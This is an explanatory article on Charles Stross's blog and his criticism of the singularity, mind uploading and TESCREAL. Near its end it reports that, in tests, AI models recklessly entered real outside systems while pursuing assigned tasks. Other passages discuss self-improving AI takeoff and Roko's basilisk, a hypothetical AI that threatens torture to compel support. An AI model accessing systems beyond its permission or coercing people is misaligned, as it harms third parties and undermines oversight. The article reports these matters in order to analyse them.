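# Charlie's Diary: Charles Stross's Blog and Its Criticism of the Singularity, TESCREAL and AI Hype

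## What is Charlie's Diary, and how did a singularity novelist come to write it?

Charlie's Diary, at antipope.org, is the blog of Charles Stross, a British science fiction and fantasy writer who lives in Edinburgh. Stross became known in the early 2000s for stories about the technological singularity, a predicted point at which progress driven by artificial intelligence becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. Some readers read the stories as predictions. On the blog, Stross has argued against the idea, the movements that grew up around it and, more recently, the way technology companies sell AI.

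### The blog, its readers and its guests

The blog was running by June 2005, when Stross posted an introduction to the free electronic edition of his novel *Accelerando*. Most entries are less combative than the blog's reputation suggests. In *The Regicide Report*, for example, Stross (2026) gave the publication date of a comic horror novel, told readers which editions would come without copy protection, and admitted he was planning yet another rewrite of a different book. It was the last of fourteen posts in a little over nine months from 11 April 2025, about one every three weeks. Stross warned readers more than once that the pace would be slow.

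Only one of the fourteen, "Barnum's Law of CEOs" (9 December 2025), is mainly about AI. Several others criticise it in passing. The rest include a long essay on the switch from fossil fuels to solar power, a list of favourite webcomics, notes on how a novel came about and a sketch for a remake of *Doctor Strangelove*. Older posts ranged as widely. Futurismic's *Charlie Stross' 21st Century crystal ball* recommended a "21st Century FAQ" in which Stross discussed, among other things, which political ideology would save us. Posts about the future became rare in 2025. Stross explained in "Interim update" (23 September 2025) that the future looked too grim, with far-right movements rising in many countries at once. Poor health and two unfinished novels slowed his other posts.

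Stross often asks commenters for recommendations or gives them a topic to argue about, and sometimes rules a subject out beforehand. In an April 2025 post with personal news, he told readers that advice was not welcome. He also argues back in the comments. When the economist Robin Hanson mentioned Stross's 2011 essay *Three arguments against the singularity* on the blog Overcoming Bias, a reader there pointed to the further explanation Stross had given in the comments on the essay. CodeProject's copy of the essay keeps part of that thread without the names. In it, a commenter worried about threats to human survival asked what the author would do with $100,000 to give to charity. Someone, almost certainly Stross, replied that this was an awkward sum. With $100 one could roll a die to choose among six good causes, the sixth being a round at the pub, and with $100 million one could set up a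 foundation.

Regulars treated guest writers the same way. The Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder wrote at least nine guest posts in 2011 and later republished the ninth elsewhere, sending anyone who wanted the original "sniping, and general carpet-chewing" back to Stross's site. *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (Schroeder, 2011), the ninth post, made an argument from professional foresight, the trade of planning for several possible futures at once. Its practitioners usually write a set of contrasting scenarios, often four, so that no plan rests on a single guess. The danger is what Schroeder called the default future, the one everybody assumes is coming, such as the one France planned for when it built the Maginot Line.

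Schroeder thought that the singularity, once a shocking alternative, had become a default future of this kind. It was now an orthodoxy, a set of beliefs about computing, intelligence and social change that support each other. Schroeder thought a single rival scenario would not displace it, so he proposed a rival set of beliefs called the Rewilding. In it, intelligence has no special power to transform the world from outside. Values drive change, bodies shape values, and artificial systems improve by becoming more like natural ones. Schroeder was not much concerned with whether any of this was true, because he wanted to give planners a second view to compare with the first.

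Another novelist, Ramez Naam, wrote guest posts in February 2014. SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) summarised them as arguing that the singularity was further off than enthusiasts supposed. Both guests broadly agreed with Stross, though for different reasons.

### The ideas Stross was working from

Stross's main source is an essay that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and said it would be caused by the technological creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. In the abstract, which also appears in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years,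 by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly after.

The mechanism is a loop. If people can build an artificial intelligence on a computer, that intelligence can design a better computer, which can run a better intelligence, and so on. Each round may take less time than the one before. The whole process could take decades or a weekend. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or months, usually by improving itself. A slow takeoff is gradual enough for institutions to react.

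Mind uploading is a separate idea that often appears alongside the first. It means copying a person's mind to run on a computer. In Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb (2012), *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, a discussion on the early online community the WELL, the writer Jon Lebkowsky doubted that anyone could do this, and Stross recommended *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that scans a thin layer of a patient's brain, builds a program that behaves as the layer does, lets the program take over the layer's connections and then removes the tissue. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty and the patient, who has been awake throughout, is software. In his 2011 essay, Stross told readers to read Vinge and Moravec before continuing, because they supplied "the fertilizer" for the whole genre.

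### From pharmacy to *Accelerando*

Stross was born in Leeds in 1964, qualified as a pharmacist in 1987 and knew by the following year that pharmacy was a mistake. *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (Lebkowsky, 2003), an earlier WELL discussion, tells the story largely in Stross's own words. After a one-year conversion course in computer science, Stross spent about four years as a technical writer and then worked for a series of web start-ups in Scotland. The last was Datacash, a payments company, which Stross joined as its first programmer two weeks before it legally existed and left two months after it went public. A hostile takeover eliminated the next job before it began. Stross, who already wrote a magazine column on Linux, went freelance in June 2000 and was writing fiction full time by late 2003. Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009) pointed readers to a longer version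 of the story, in twelve parts and 25,000 words.

Stross's singularity fiction came out of his start-up years. In *Charlie Stross* (2011), the podcaster Nikola Danaylov linked "Lobsters", the story that made Stross's name, to his work as a "code monkey" in the first dotcom boom. The story appeared in *Asimov's Science Fiction* in June 2001. Its main character, Manfred Macx, gives away business ideas and lives on the gratitude of the people he makes rich. He takes a call from what seems to be a Russian AI that wants to defect. The callers turn out to be the uploaded nervous systems of spiny lobsters, looking for somewhere to live where humans will leave them alone.

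Eight more stories followed by the end of 2004, and together they became *Accelerando* (2005), which won the 2006 Locus Award for best science fiction novel. The book follows three generations of Macx's family through a singularity. By the end, machine intelligences are taking the planets apart to build computers, and the surviving humans are refugees around Saturn. Stross marks the story's progress by the solar system's computing power per kilogram of matter, a measure he borrowed from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles* rates the novel the genre's fullest attempt to show what a singularity would do to human life, and names Vinge's concept as the largest influence on Stross's career.

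*Singularity Sky* was published earlier, in 2003, though Stross had sent it to a publisher as early as 1998. It is set after the singularity. A godlike AI, the Eschaton, polices the universe, and a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, the Festival, arrives at a backward colony. In Glenn's (2020) summary in *Diamond Age 75 (72)*, the Festival trades machines that can make almost anything for information and entertainment, and the repressive government that owns the colony sends a fleet. Stross described the book as a critique of conservatism.

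The third novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), written with Cory Doctorow, is a farce. Its title mocks the singularity as a secular copy of the Christian Rapture, in which the faithful rise to heaven. The novelist Ken MacLeod had popularised the phrase, though he told Stross it came from elsewhere. The hero is a Welsh technophobe called up to serve on a jury that must decide which inventions Earth should accept from the posthumans in orbit. The book grew out of a thousand abandoned words that Stross sent to Doctorow, and it stalled for years because the two never had free time together. In Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011), Stross blamed the magazine for getting the book finished. *Locus* had run an April Fool's story announcing that the pair would write a sequel to *Atlas Shrugged*, and the joke got them talking again.

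Much of the raw material came from the Extropians, a libertarian-leaning movement that wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. From the 1990s, people on its mailing list discussed AI, uploading and cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival. Stross took part from early in that decade and met MacLeod there. The Extropians were also a target, since one reader in the 2003 discussion had enjoyed *Singularity Sky* as a parody of them. Stross replied as a self-described "fellow-traveller" who did not accept all of the movement's ideas and found some of its proposed methods dubious, but had no argument with its goals and principles.

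Given these books, people understandably took Stross for a believer in the singularity. In August 2004 *Popular Science* presented Stross and Doctorow, both former programmers, as guides to a future beyond the singularity, according to *The Singularity Blinds Sci-Fi*, a summary by foobsr on the technology site Slashdot. Danaylov started a blog and podcast about the singularity partly because of *Accelerando*. On LessWrong, a forum whose members worry about advanced AI, *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* treats the novel as a possible future.

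Stross describes *Accelerando* as darker than "reasonably nice". In a May 2013 blog post about writing the novel, he pointed out that most of humanity dies in the background, and that the family's charming robot cat is a superintelligence that manipulates them. Readers can miss this because the book moves so fast. Macx lives with "a constant burn of future shock" (Alvin Toffler's term for the disorientation people feel when too much changes too quickly), and the prose gives readers the same feeling. In 2018, Stross likened the technique to turning a fire-hose of ideas on readers until they drowned. On that account, the novel is meant to produce future shock, and its accuracy as a forecast hardly matters. This is perhaps a little convenient, since in 2003 Stross had called it "a bit more rigorous" than *Singularity Sky* because it started so much closer to the present.

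### Did Stross stop believing?

Stross probably didn't lose faith in the singularity, because there is little sign that he believed in it, at least from 2003 onwards. (His views in the 1990s, when he was on the mailing list, are harder to know.) Asked in 2003 how plausible *Singularity Sky* was, he answered "not very". He included the Eschaton, a tame godlike AI, because a writer who wants spaceships and human heroes in the far future has to explain why superhuman machines have not made both irrelevant. He also doubted that anyone could amplify intelligence before finding out what intelligence is.

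In a *Guardian* interview with Damien G. Walter of 9 June 2008, quoted in *The Rapture of the Nerds* (Canavan, 2008), Stross said that the singularity had become "a substitute for magic pixie dust". He was complaining that other novelists had misunderstood Vinge's idea and used it to make anything happen, which leaves open whether Vinge was right.

In a June 2011 essay, Stross set out his own view of the singularity, which his novels had never required him to state. The essay begins with the emails he kept getting from people who had read *Accelerando* and assumed that its author was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". His short reply was "Santa Claus doesn't exist." At greater length, he wrote that he could not prove a hard takeoff or uploading was impossible, but he thought both were poor bets and considered it unwise to live as though they would arrive within his lifetime. Boing Boing's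 *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) presented the essay, accurately enough, as the personal beliefs of someone who had written a great deal of fiction about the subject.

Stross's skepticism had hardened somewhat, though. In December 2011 he told Locus that one of the big influences of the previous five years had been Mundane SF, a school of thought associated with the novelist Geoff Ryman. Its members held that science fiction had grown lazy, relying on stock devices that might never exist. Stross's examples were faster-than-light travel, time travel, alien contact and AI. That five-year period began in 2006, the year after *Accelerando* came out as a book. But his skepticism was not yet hostile. "I'm a skeptic, not a hater," he wrote in September 2012 in the exchange with Doctorow and colleagues, adding that if everyone were uploaded tomorrow it would be kind of cool.

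By 2025 Stross's tone had changed. In "August update" (15 August 2025) he described *Ghost Engine*, a space opera he began in 2015, as "putting the boot in" on TESCREAL, a label that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and several related movements. In the same sentence he called the ideas explored in *Accelerando* half-baked. "Things upcoming" (26 November 2025) listed the new setting's rules: no general AI, no superintelligent AI, no uploading of minds to non-biological hardware and "above all no singularity". Some form of uploading evidently still exists in the setting, because *Starter Pack*, a companion novel in the same universe, deals with the politics of copying minds imperfectly.

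Between 2003 and 2025, Stross's attitude to believers in the singularity changed more than his view of the singularity itself. He once had no quarrel with the Extropians' goals and now writes fiction against their successors. His view of the singularity went from doubtful to dismissive. *Ghost Engine* is weaker evidence of that dismissal than it looks, because leaving AI out of a space opera also avoids the problem he invented the Eschaton to solve. He also gave commercial reasons for returning to the genre, chiefly that readers in bad times want escape. In January 2026 he was planning to rewrite *Ghost Engine* again, with the leads of *Starter Pack* as its new protagonists, and told readers not to expect either novel before 2027.

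## Why does Stross reject the singularity and mind uploading?

Stross made his fullest case in *Three arguments against the singularity* (June 2011), a short essay on superintelligent AI, mind uploading and the simulation argument. He admits that he can't disprove any of them, because he would have to rule out something very complicated that no one had yet seriously tried (text reproduced by CodeProject).

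Stross was milder still in the comments. A reader of Hanson's *Stross on Singularity* (2011) quoted one of Stross's replies, which begins "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen." Stross added that he was deathly tired of enthusiasts who wanted to know exactly when they could upload themselves. The essay is partly an answer to them, and Stross is often arguing about what is worth planning a life around when he seems to be arguing about what is possible.

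### Would anybody want a human-like machine?

In Vinge's account, AI becomes roughly equivalent to a human before it becomes superhuman. Stross thinks that first step is unlikely, so he thinks the later ones are too.

Stross argues that human intelligence emerges from human physiology, and that evolution kept it only because it helped primates to survive. What helps a primate is of little use to a machine, or to an owner who wants work out of it. People want computers that understand speech and hints, but they will leave out the need for sleep, the laziness, the unstable moods and the private motives. Stross does not want a self-driving car that argues about the destination, or to be "sued for maintenance by an abandoned software development project".

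Stross also thought that trying to create conscious software raises moral questions. If conscious intelligence is what gives a human life its value, then switching off a conscious program might be murder. Trying to produce consciousness with genetic algorithms, which breed many variants of a program and discard the failures, might be genocide. Stross called these questions "huge show-stoppers" and thought societies might restrict such research as they restrict destructive research on human embryos.

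This is mostly an argument that nobody would want a human-like AI, not that one cannot exist. The essay uses the premise about physiology to explain why human traits would make a bad product, although the premise sounds like a claim of impossibility. The worry about murder also makes sense only if somebody could build such an AI. A commenter under the essay, probably Stross, goes further and agrees that self-improving AI may be impossible. The commenter also raises a doubt about copying brains, because evolution may have tuned the brain so closely to running "a shaved plains ape" that nobody could easily adjust it.

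Stross's argument from lack of demand fails if a few capable people want to build the technology anyway. Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute, which hoped to create a safe superintelligence, quickly made this point, writing, "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it." He added that if one country shut the work down, the researchers would move to another. The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, quoted these lines as evidence of a crusading and totalitarian logic. That reading may be right, but such determination would make Anissimov's reply to Stross stronger. A commenter on Stross's blog offered to name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build such a machine tomorrow.

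The larger difficulty is that a machine need not be human-like to be human-level. It could lack moods, sleep and a sense of self and still match people at engineering or research, which is all that Vinge's loop requires. Another commenter told Stross that he had discussed only whether self-improving AI was possible "based on a human template", not whether it was possible in general. Members of LessWrong made the same complaint, that he conflated intelligence with consciousness, and most who commented there thought his case weak. According to a summary of the dispute by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, Anissimov and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel also argued that general intelligence need not arise or work as it does in humans. Anissimov compared this to flight, which engineers achieved without copying a bird. Stross had used flight for the opposite purpose in an email exchange at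 about the same time, writing that asking about runaway AI was like asking in 1901 whether a flapping-wing aircraft would eventually lay eggs.

Knapp (2011), in *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?*, began a three-part discussion of the essay for *Forbes* and broadly agreed with Stross about AI. According to IEET, Knapp thought computers were excellent at particular kinds of thinking, but that their intelligence would not be independent or well-rounded enough to start improving itself.

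Hanson's criticism is more telling because he didn't believe in runaway AI either. He had just published his own essay against it, which Stross had linked to approvingly, but he found Stross's post "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Hanson wrote that most thoughtful singularity fans would agree that designers would make AI helpful and leave out human failings. But we can infer little from this about when powerful AI will appear, how fast it will improve, whether the improvement will happen in one place, or how fast the economy will grow as a result. Stross's post does not really engage with these questions, which were the ones in dispute.

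### The machine with no self

Stross predicted no hard takeoff, no slow takeoff and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst". He expected people to live instead among increasingly solicitous machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He thought disaster was a risk only "if we harbour self-destructive impulses".

He took the design for such a machine from Karl Schroeder and used it in his novel *Rule 34*. On this view, consciousness is a way for a body to model its own internal states. People usually model themselves, but some people with brain damage project their identity onto an outside object, and others believe they are dead. If identity can be projected in this way, an engineer could make a machine project its identity onto its owner. The machine would then feel the owner's needs as its own and have no self to compete with them. It would no more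 deliberately turn on its owner or try to make itself more intelligent than a person's right hand would "grow a motorcycle" and ride away, though it might hurt the owner by accident.

The comparison with a hand assumes its conclusion. A hand has no goals, but an assistant with a job to do has at least one, and it could do almost any job better if it were more capable and stayed switched on. LessWrong readers raised this objection in 2011, citing the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's work on drives that systems with very different goals would share. Stross had given a reason to expect no selfish machines, but a machine could try to improve itself entirely for its owner's sake.

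### Uploading, souls and bodies

Stross is more open to uploading, which he calls "not obviously impossible" unless you think mind and body are separate. His first objection is the social conflict it would cause. A working upload would imply that a person is a pattern in a brain, with no immortal soul, and people who believe their dead relatives are in heaven would fight that conclusion. He expected a worse fight than the one over abortion, and "a holy war to end holy wars" before uploading became widespread.

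A comment, evidently by Stross, presented this as a dilemma. If there is a soul, the computer holds either a soulless copy or a soul cut off from its creator, and believers will call the procedure killing or blasphemy. If there is no soul, the dead have ceased to exist. Several religious readers were not persuaded. One Christian asked why the soul could not go wherever the consciousness went. Another pointed out that Christian writers had discussed intelligent beings without souls for centuries, in arguments about dwarfs and other mythical creatures. A third reader, drawing on experience of churches, replied that theologians might cope with the idea but ordinary churchgoers would not.

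Even if the third reader is right, religious opposition would not necessarily stop uploading everywhere. It could make uploading illegal in some places and dangerous in others, but some LessWrong members thought that largely secular countries in East Asia might go ahead.

The second objection concerns the body. Stross quotes Moravec, who had compared an uploaded human among native AIs to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins. The upload would need a simulated body and surroundings. Because these use computing power, it would feel constant economic pressure to give them up. Stross doubted that people could do without them. He cited the biologist E. O. Wilson's biophilia hypothesis, which holds that humans have an inborn attachment to other living things, and suspected that the body would be harder to upload than the mind. But a computer able to run a brain could probably run a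 passable body too. Hanson agreed that unmodified uploads would lose out eventually, but said this didn't settle whether they would arrive before powerful AI or how long they would dominate.

Three years later Ramez Naam gave a more practical reason for doubt in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the first of his guest posts. He described a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons, about as many as he said a cat has. It ran on 147,456 processors and took 600 seconds to reproduce one second of activity. If computers kept getting a hundred times faster each decade, a computer could simulate a human brain at full speed by about 2035 to 2040.

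Getting the brain into the computer is harder. The best scanners that left the patient alive could not distinguish groups smaller than about 10,000 neurons. To map individual connections, a laboratory had to cut the brain into slices 30 nanometres thick. Nobody knew how much detail the copy would need. The simulated neurons had no receptors for drugs, so it was unclear whether antidepressants or coffee would affect an upload. Naam still believed uploading was possible, but he planned to let someone else go first.

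### The simulation argument

The third argument is about an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose that a fraction *f* of civilisations like ours become able to simulate their ancestors in full, conscious detail and choose to do so, and that each runs *N* simulations. For every real history there are *fN* simulated ones, and the share of people living in simulations is *fN*/(*fN* + 1). If only one civilisation in a thousand does this, but each runs a million simulations, the share is 99.9%. Anyone who accepts those numbers and has no other evidence should conclude that they are probably simulated.

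Stross suspected that beings capable of running such simulations would not bother to simulate ancestors as primitive as us. Hanson's answer follows from the formula, since a small *f* does not weaken the argument much if *N* is enormous. Stross was more convincing when he said that people inside a simulation could not test the claim, and that it would make a good framework for "a postmodern high-tech religion". The claim also offers little guidance on how to live, whether or not it is true.

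The simulation argument also has little to do with the singularity, as LessWrong readers complained, since hardly anyone treats it as a reason to expect one. Stross seems to have included it because the same people tended to discuss all three ideas. The religious comparison became much more important to his later writing.

### Naam's ceiling and Hertling's reply

Naam's post also restated the argument about demand. He wrote that nobody knew how to build a sentient AI, no company would profit from one, and no investor would want to deal with the question of whether it could vote. He argued that an AI secretary that only seemed sentient would sell just as well.

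He then added an argument missing from Stross's essay, about how fast an AI could improve itself. Most interesting problems get harder faster than they get bigger. Suppose that the work needed to design a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and that a team with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2. The AI does twice as much work as the team in the same time, but doubling the work multiplies the intelligence of the mind it can design by only √2, to about 2.8. The next machine reaches about 3.4 and the one after that 3.7. The gains shrink from roughly 40% to 19% to 9%, and the series never passes 4.

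Naam's original post made this argument incorrectly, with the AI designing a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern pointed out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a program can always copy itself, so its successor need never be worse. Naam's second guest post used a reader's graphs for several levels of difficulty, and nearly all of the graphs flattened out.

The ceiling depends on every generation having the same time and the same computers, and starting from nothing. Naam acknowledged that the graphs left out new hardware. If each machine could add to the work already done, growth under the squared difficulty would be steady and have no ceiling, and a growing supply of computers would make it accelerate. Gwern also objected that the limit might not matter much, because an AI that stopped improving somewhere above human level could still transform the world. Humans run the planet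 with brains that, by his count, have about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, even though the extra neurons surely brought diminishing returns.

Naam's best evidence was Intel, where tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores designed better processors, which then helped design the next ones. Despite this feedback loop, the time computing power took to double stayed roughly constant instead of shrinking. This is good evidence against a hard takeoff. But a constant doubling time is still exponential growth, so the example doesn't support Stross in ruling out slow takeoffs too.

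The novelist William Hertling shared Naam's doubts about hard takeoffs and added that testing takes time. If an AI needed 10,000 computers to run and wanted to try 1,000 improvements at twelve hours each, one round would take 1.4 years. But if computing power doubled every eighteen months, the same AI would need about 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. There could then be a population of such AIs, thinking faster than people and with different motives. Hertling counted that as a singularity, even without a hard takeoff.

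Hertling also disputed the claim about incentives. He noted that governments and companies were already spending billions. Lonely people might want a companion with opinions, and more than half the audience at one conference said they would like the android Data from *Star Trek* as a friend. More importantly, he argued, useful machines need initiative. A self-driving car should look for a faster route without being asked, and a customer-service agent has to balance a happy customer against the cost. Both need goals and flexible ways of pursuing them. He added that ethical concerns had not prevented nuclear bombs. His point about initiative is the strongest early reply to Stross's first argument, because it implies that even the tools Stross thought people would buy need to be goal-driven.

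### The forecast in 2026

The only time limit Stross set was his own lifetime, so it is too early to say whether he was right. But some of his premises are easier to check now than they were in 2011.

Stross's first argument is that human-equivalent AI is unlikely. The evaluation group METR tests models on tasks rated by how long people took to do them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that in METR's original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added that the abilities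 that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Models made these gains without a primate's body or evolutionary history. Stross was right that builders would leave out human traits such as sleeping and sulking, but this has not limited the machines' abilities. He thought nobody would build a human-equivalent AI because people want useful tools, but demand for those tools helped fund the progress.

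AI models still can't be called human-equivalent across the whole range of work. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, so the doubling time may be a poor guide to progress in judgement.

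The best evidence on the claim that there would be no "AI-mediated exponential outburst" concerns AI research itself. METR examined how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. This counts against Naam's ceiling, though not decisively, because his model held computing power fixed and Anthropic's has grown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which limits how far outsiders can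 check these findings.

Deciding what to study may be the weaker part of the loop. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works less well when success is hard to define or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example. This somewhat supports Naam's suspicion that designing better minds is unusually hard. It doesn't support Stross's broader forecast, since AI can speed up research a good deal while people still choose the direction. There has been no hard takeoff, but the past two years look increasingly like the slow takeoff that Stross also ruled out.

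Most AI products do resemble the serving hand, because they wait for instructions and try to be helpful. But Stross's assurance that such machines would be dangerous only to people with self-destructive impulses is doubtful. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that the company's models had recklessly entered real outside systems while pursuing assigned tasks during tests. Stross had allowed for accidental harm to a machine's owner, but these systems belonged to other people.

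## Why does Stross call the beliefs of rationalists and tech billionaires a religion?

Stross's 2011 essay on the singularity considered whether uploading and superintelligent AI were likely. About a week later, in "Federov's Rapture", he traced these ideas to a Russian Orthodox librarian. Over the following years this grew into his main complaint about rationalists and technology billionaires. He thinks they have rebuilt Christianity out of science fiction, mostly without noticing, and that some of them are rich enough to impose it on everyone else.

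Stross's complaint combines several claims that could be true or false independently. An idea with religious origins can still be true, and a billionaire can pursue a dangerous project without having found it in a novel.

### Raising the dead by science

Nikolai Fyodorov (or Federov), a librarian in nineteenth-century Russia, argued that Christians should use science to resurrect all their ancestors, rather than wait for God to do it, and find room for them on other worlds. Cosmism, the Russian movement that grew out of his ideas, treated immortality and the settlement of space as humanity's destiny. Stross called Fyodorov's writings one of the "taproots" of the thinking of the Extropians, the mailing-list movement that had supplied much of the material for *Accelerando*.

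Readers were unimpressed in the LessWrong thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* (2011). The member who posted the link wondered whether the point was anything more than guilt by association. Another asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one. A third pointed out that nobody considers the Enlightenment antisemitic, even though it owed a good deal to the Protestant Reformation, which began with Martin Luther, a vicious antisemite. One member wrote that Fyodorov's beliefs would count against modern transhumanists only if they shared some mistake of his other than transhumanism itself.

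One reader thought instead that Stross had given no conclusion because he was not really arguing for one, and that the post was a "comment hook" meant to start a friendly conversation among the blog's regulars. That fits how Stross runs the blog, but it also means that the first stage of his case presented history without an argument.

Stross's history is also open to question. Russians and Californians could have reached the same ideas separately, since anyone who hopes to abolish death by technology will soon wonder about the people who have already died, and then about overcrowding. In a 2023 magazine article Stross called cosmism "pervasive" in science fiction, but he named nobody who had carried it from Moscow to Silicon Valley. His strongest example is probably spaceflight. At an event that The Space Review covered, he joked that a Soviet "religious imperative" and the American sense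 of manifest destiny together made "a very heady brew". He was sceptical of settling space, and suggested that people try the Gobi Desert first.

### Roko's basilisk

The second religious parallel was closer than the first because it included an equivalent of hell. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a future AI might torture people who had failed to help build it. LessWrong's account of this starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing.

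Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so the standard theory of rational choice recommends it. But if you play against an exact copy of yourself, you will both make the same choice, so you get $10 if you cooperate and $1 if you defect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed a "timeless" decision theory that recommends cooperating in this case, because it takes account of connections between two agents' choices even when neither choice causes the other.

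Roko noticed that such a connection might work across time. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob will exist later. Alice knows exactly how Bob will reason, and knows he will treat her well if she left him money and badly if she did not. So she has a reason to pay him before he exists.

Roko's argument puts a benevolent superintelligence in Bob's place. Around 150,000 people die each day, many of whom it could have saved, so it would want people to build it as soon as possible. It might therefore commit itself to punishing anyone who knew about the threats to humanity's survival and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. If that person had died, the AI could punish a simulation of them, and Yudkowsky among others held that a good enough copy of you is you. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered the argument, because they were best placed to model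 its reasoning. People call the argument a basilisk, after the reptile that kills with a glance, because reading it supposedly puts you in danger.

Stross wrote a long post about the basilisk, probably in February 2013. This account of his conclusion is second-hand. In *Roko's Basilisk, or Why We're All Going to Robot Hell*, a member of the Penny Arcade forums reported that Stross had found the AI much the same as the Christian God of Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to worship God in case he exists and punishes unbelievers. The member then asked why we ascribe a human emotion like retribution to something by definition beyond our understanding. Stross seems to have made the same point.

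The comparison with damnation is apt. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed account, advises readers to substitute "God" for "artificial intelligence" and "prayer" for bargaining with a future AI. The anthropologist Beth Singler made a scholarly version of the argument in *Roko's Basilisk, or Pascal's?* (2016), which treats the thought experiment as implicit religion, a term for secular commitments that work like religious ones.

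The doubt about retribution is misplaced, however. As another forum member replied, the AI in Roko's argument is not angry. It punishes people to make its threat credible, for the sake of everyone who would benefit from its arriving sooner. A better objection, which LessWrong's members made at the time, is that carrying out the threat would use up resources and change nothing, because once the AI exists the threat has already worked or failed.

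Yudkowsky thought his own decision theory might get around that objection, but he gave others. Alice has to know Bob's reasoning in detail, and nobody knows a future AI that well. The AI would also do best if people believed the threat and it then used no resources on torturing anyone. A sensible person should also refuse to give in to blackmail, which removes the reason to attempt it.

According to LessWrong, most members rejected the argument, and outsiders came to think otherwise because Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Critics took the ban as proof of belief in the argument. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea. Roko was arguing that nobody should build an AI of this kind, but several critics thought he was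 raising money for one.

LessWrong has a stake in people believing this version, and the deletions make it harder to check. Still, LessWrong points out that the critics offered no evidence of widespread belief apart from the ban. There is evidence that the idea distressed a few people. Yudkowsky's deletion notice mentioned psychological damage to some readers, and in *Open Thread, February 15-28, 2013* someone asked where to get help for mental health problems that the forbidden post had triggered. Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to it.

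So the basilisk is poor evidence that rationalists believe in damnation. RationalWiki's more careful criticism is that LessWrong rejected the conclusion but accepted nearly all of the premises. If that is right, Stross had a point, because a clever member could build a doctrine of hell from ideas the community already took seriously. But members also used the same ideas to argue against that doctrine, and people don't usually treat a creed that way.

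### The Torment Nexus

Stross made his full case in "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", a talk he gave in Stuttgart and posted on the blog by 10 November 2023. The title comes from a 2021 tweet by the writer and game designer Alex Blechman. In the tweet, a science fiction author says he invented the Torment Nexus as a warning, and a technology company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*.

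In a passage quoted in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (Werdmuller, 2023), Stross, "speaking as a science fiction writer", offered a "heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchy. The apology is partly a joke, but it depends on the serious claim that science fiction writers are entertainers who make up futures to earn a living, and that rich readers have mistaken those futures for plans.

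Stross borrowed the name for the readers' ideology from Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres. TESCREAL has seven parts:

- Transhumanism aims to extend human abilities and lifespans.
- Extropianism adds space colonies, uploading and AI.
- Singularitarianism looks forward to the singularity.
- Cosmism supplies the destiny in space.
- Rationalism here means the LessWrong community and its methods.
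- Effective altruism tries to work out, with evidence and arithmetic, how to do the most good.
- Longtermism gives great weight to future generations because there may be so many of them.

Stross criticised the last two most harshly. In a passage of the talk reproduced in the blog post *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we're living*, he described longtermism as the belief that we should discount harm to living people, such as climate change, if this brings us closer to colonising the universe. On this view, the needs of trillions of people who do not exist yet outweigh those of today's poor. He said longtermism posits a destiny for humanity, "which of necessity makes it a secular religion", and that anyone who doubts the plan becomes a heretic.

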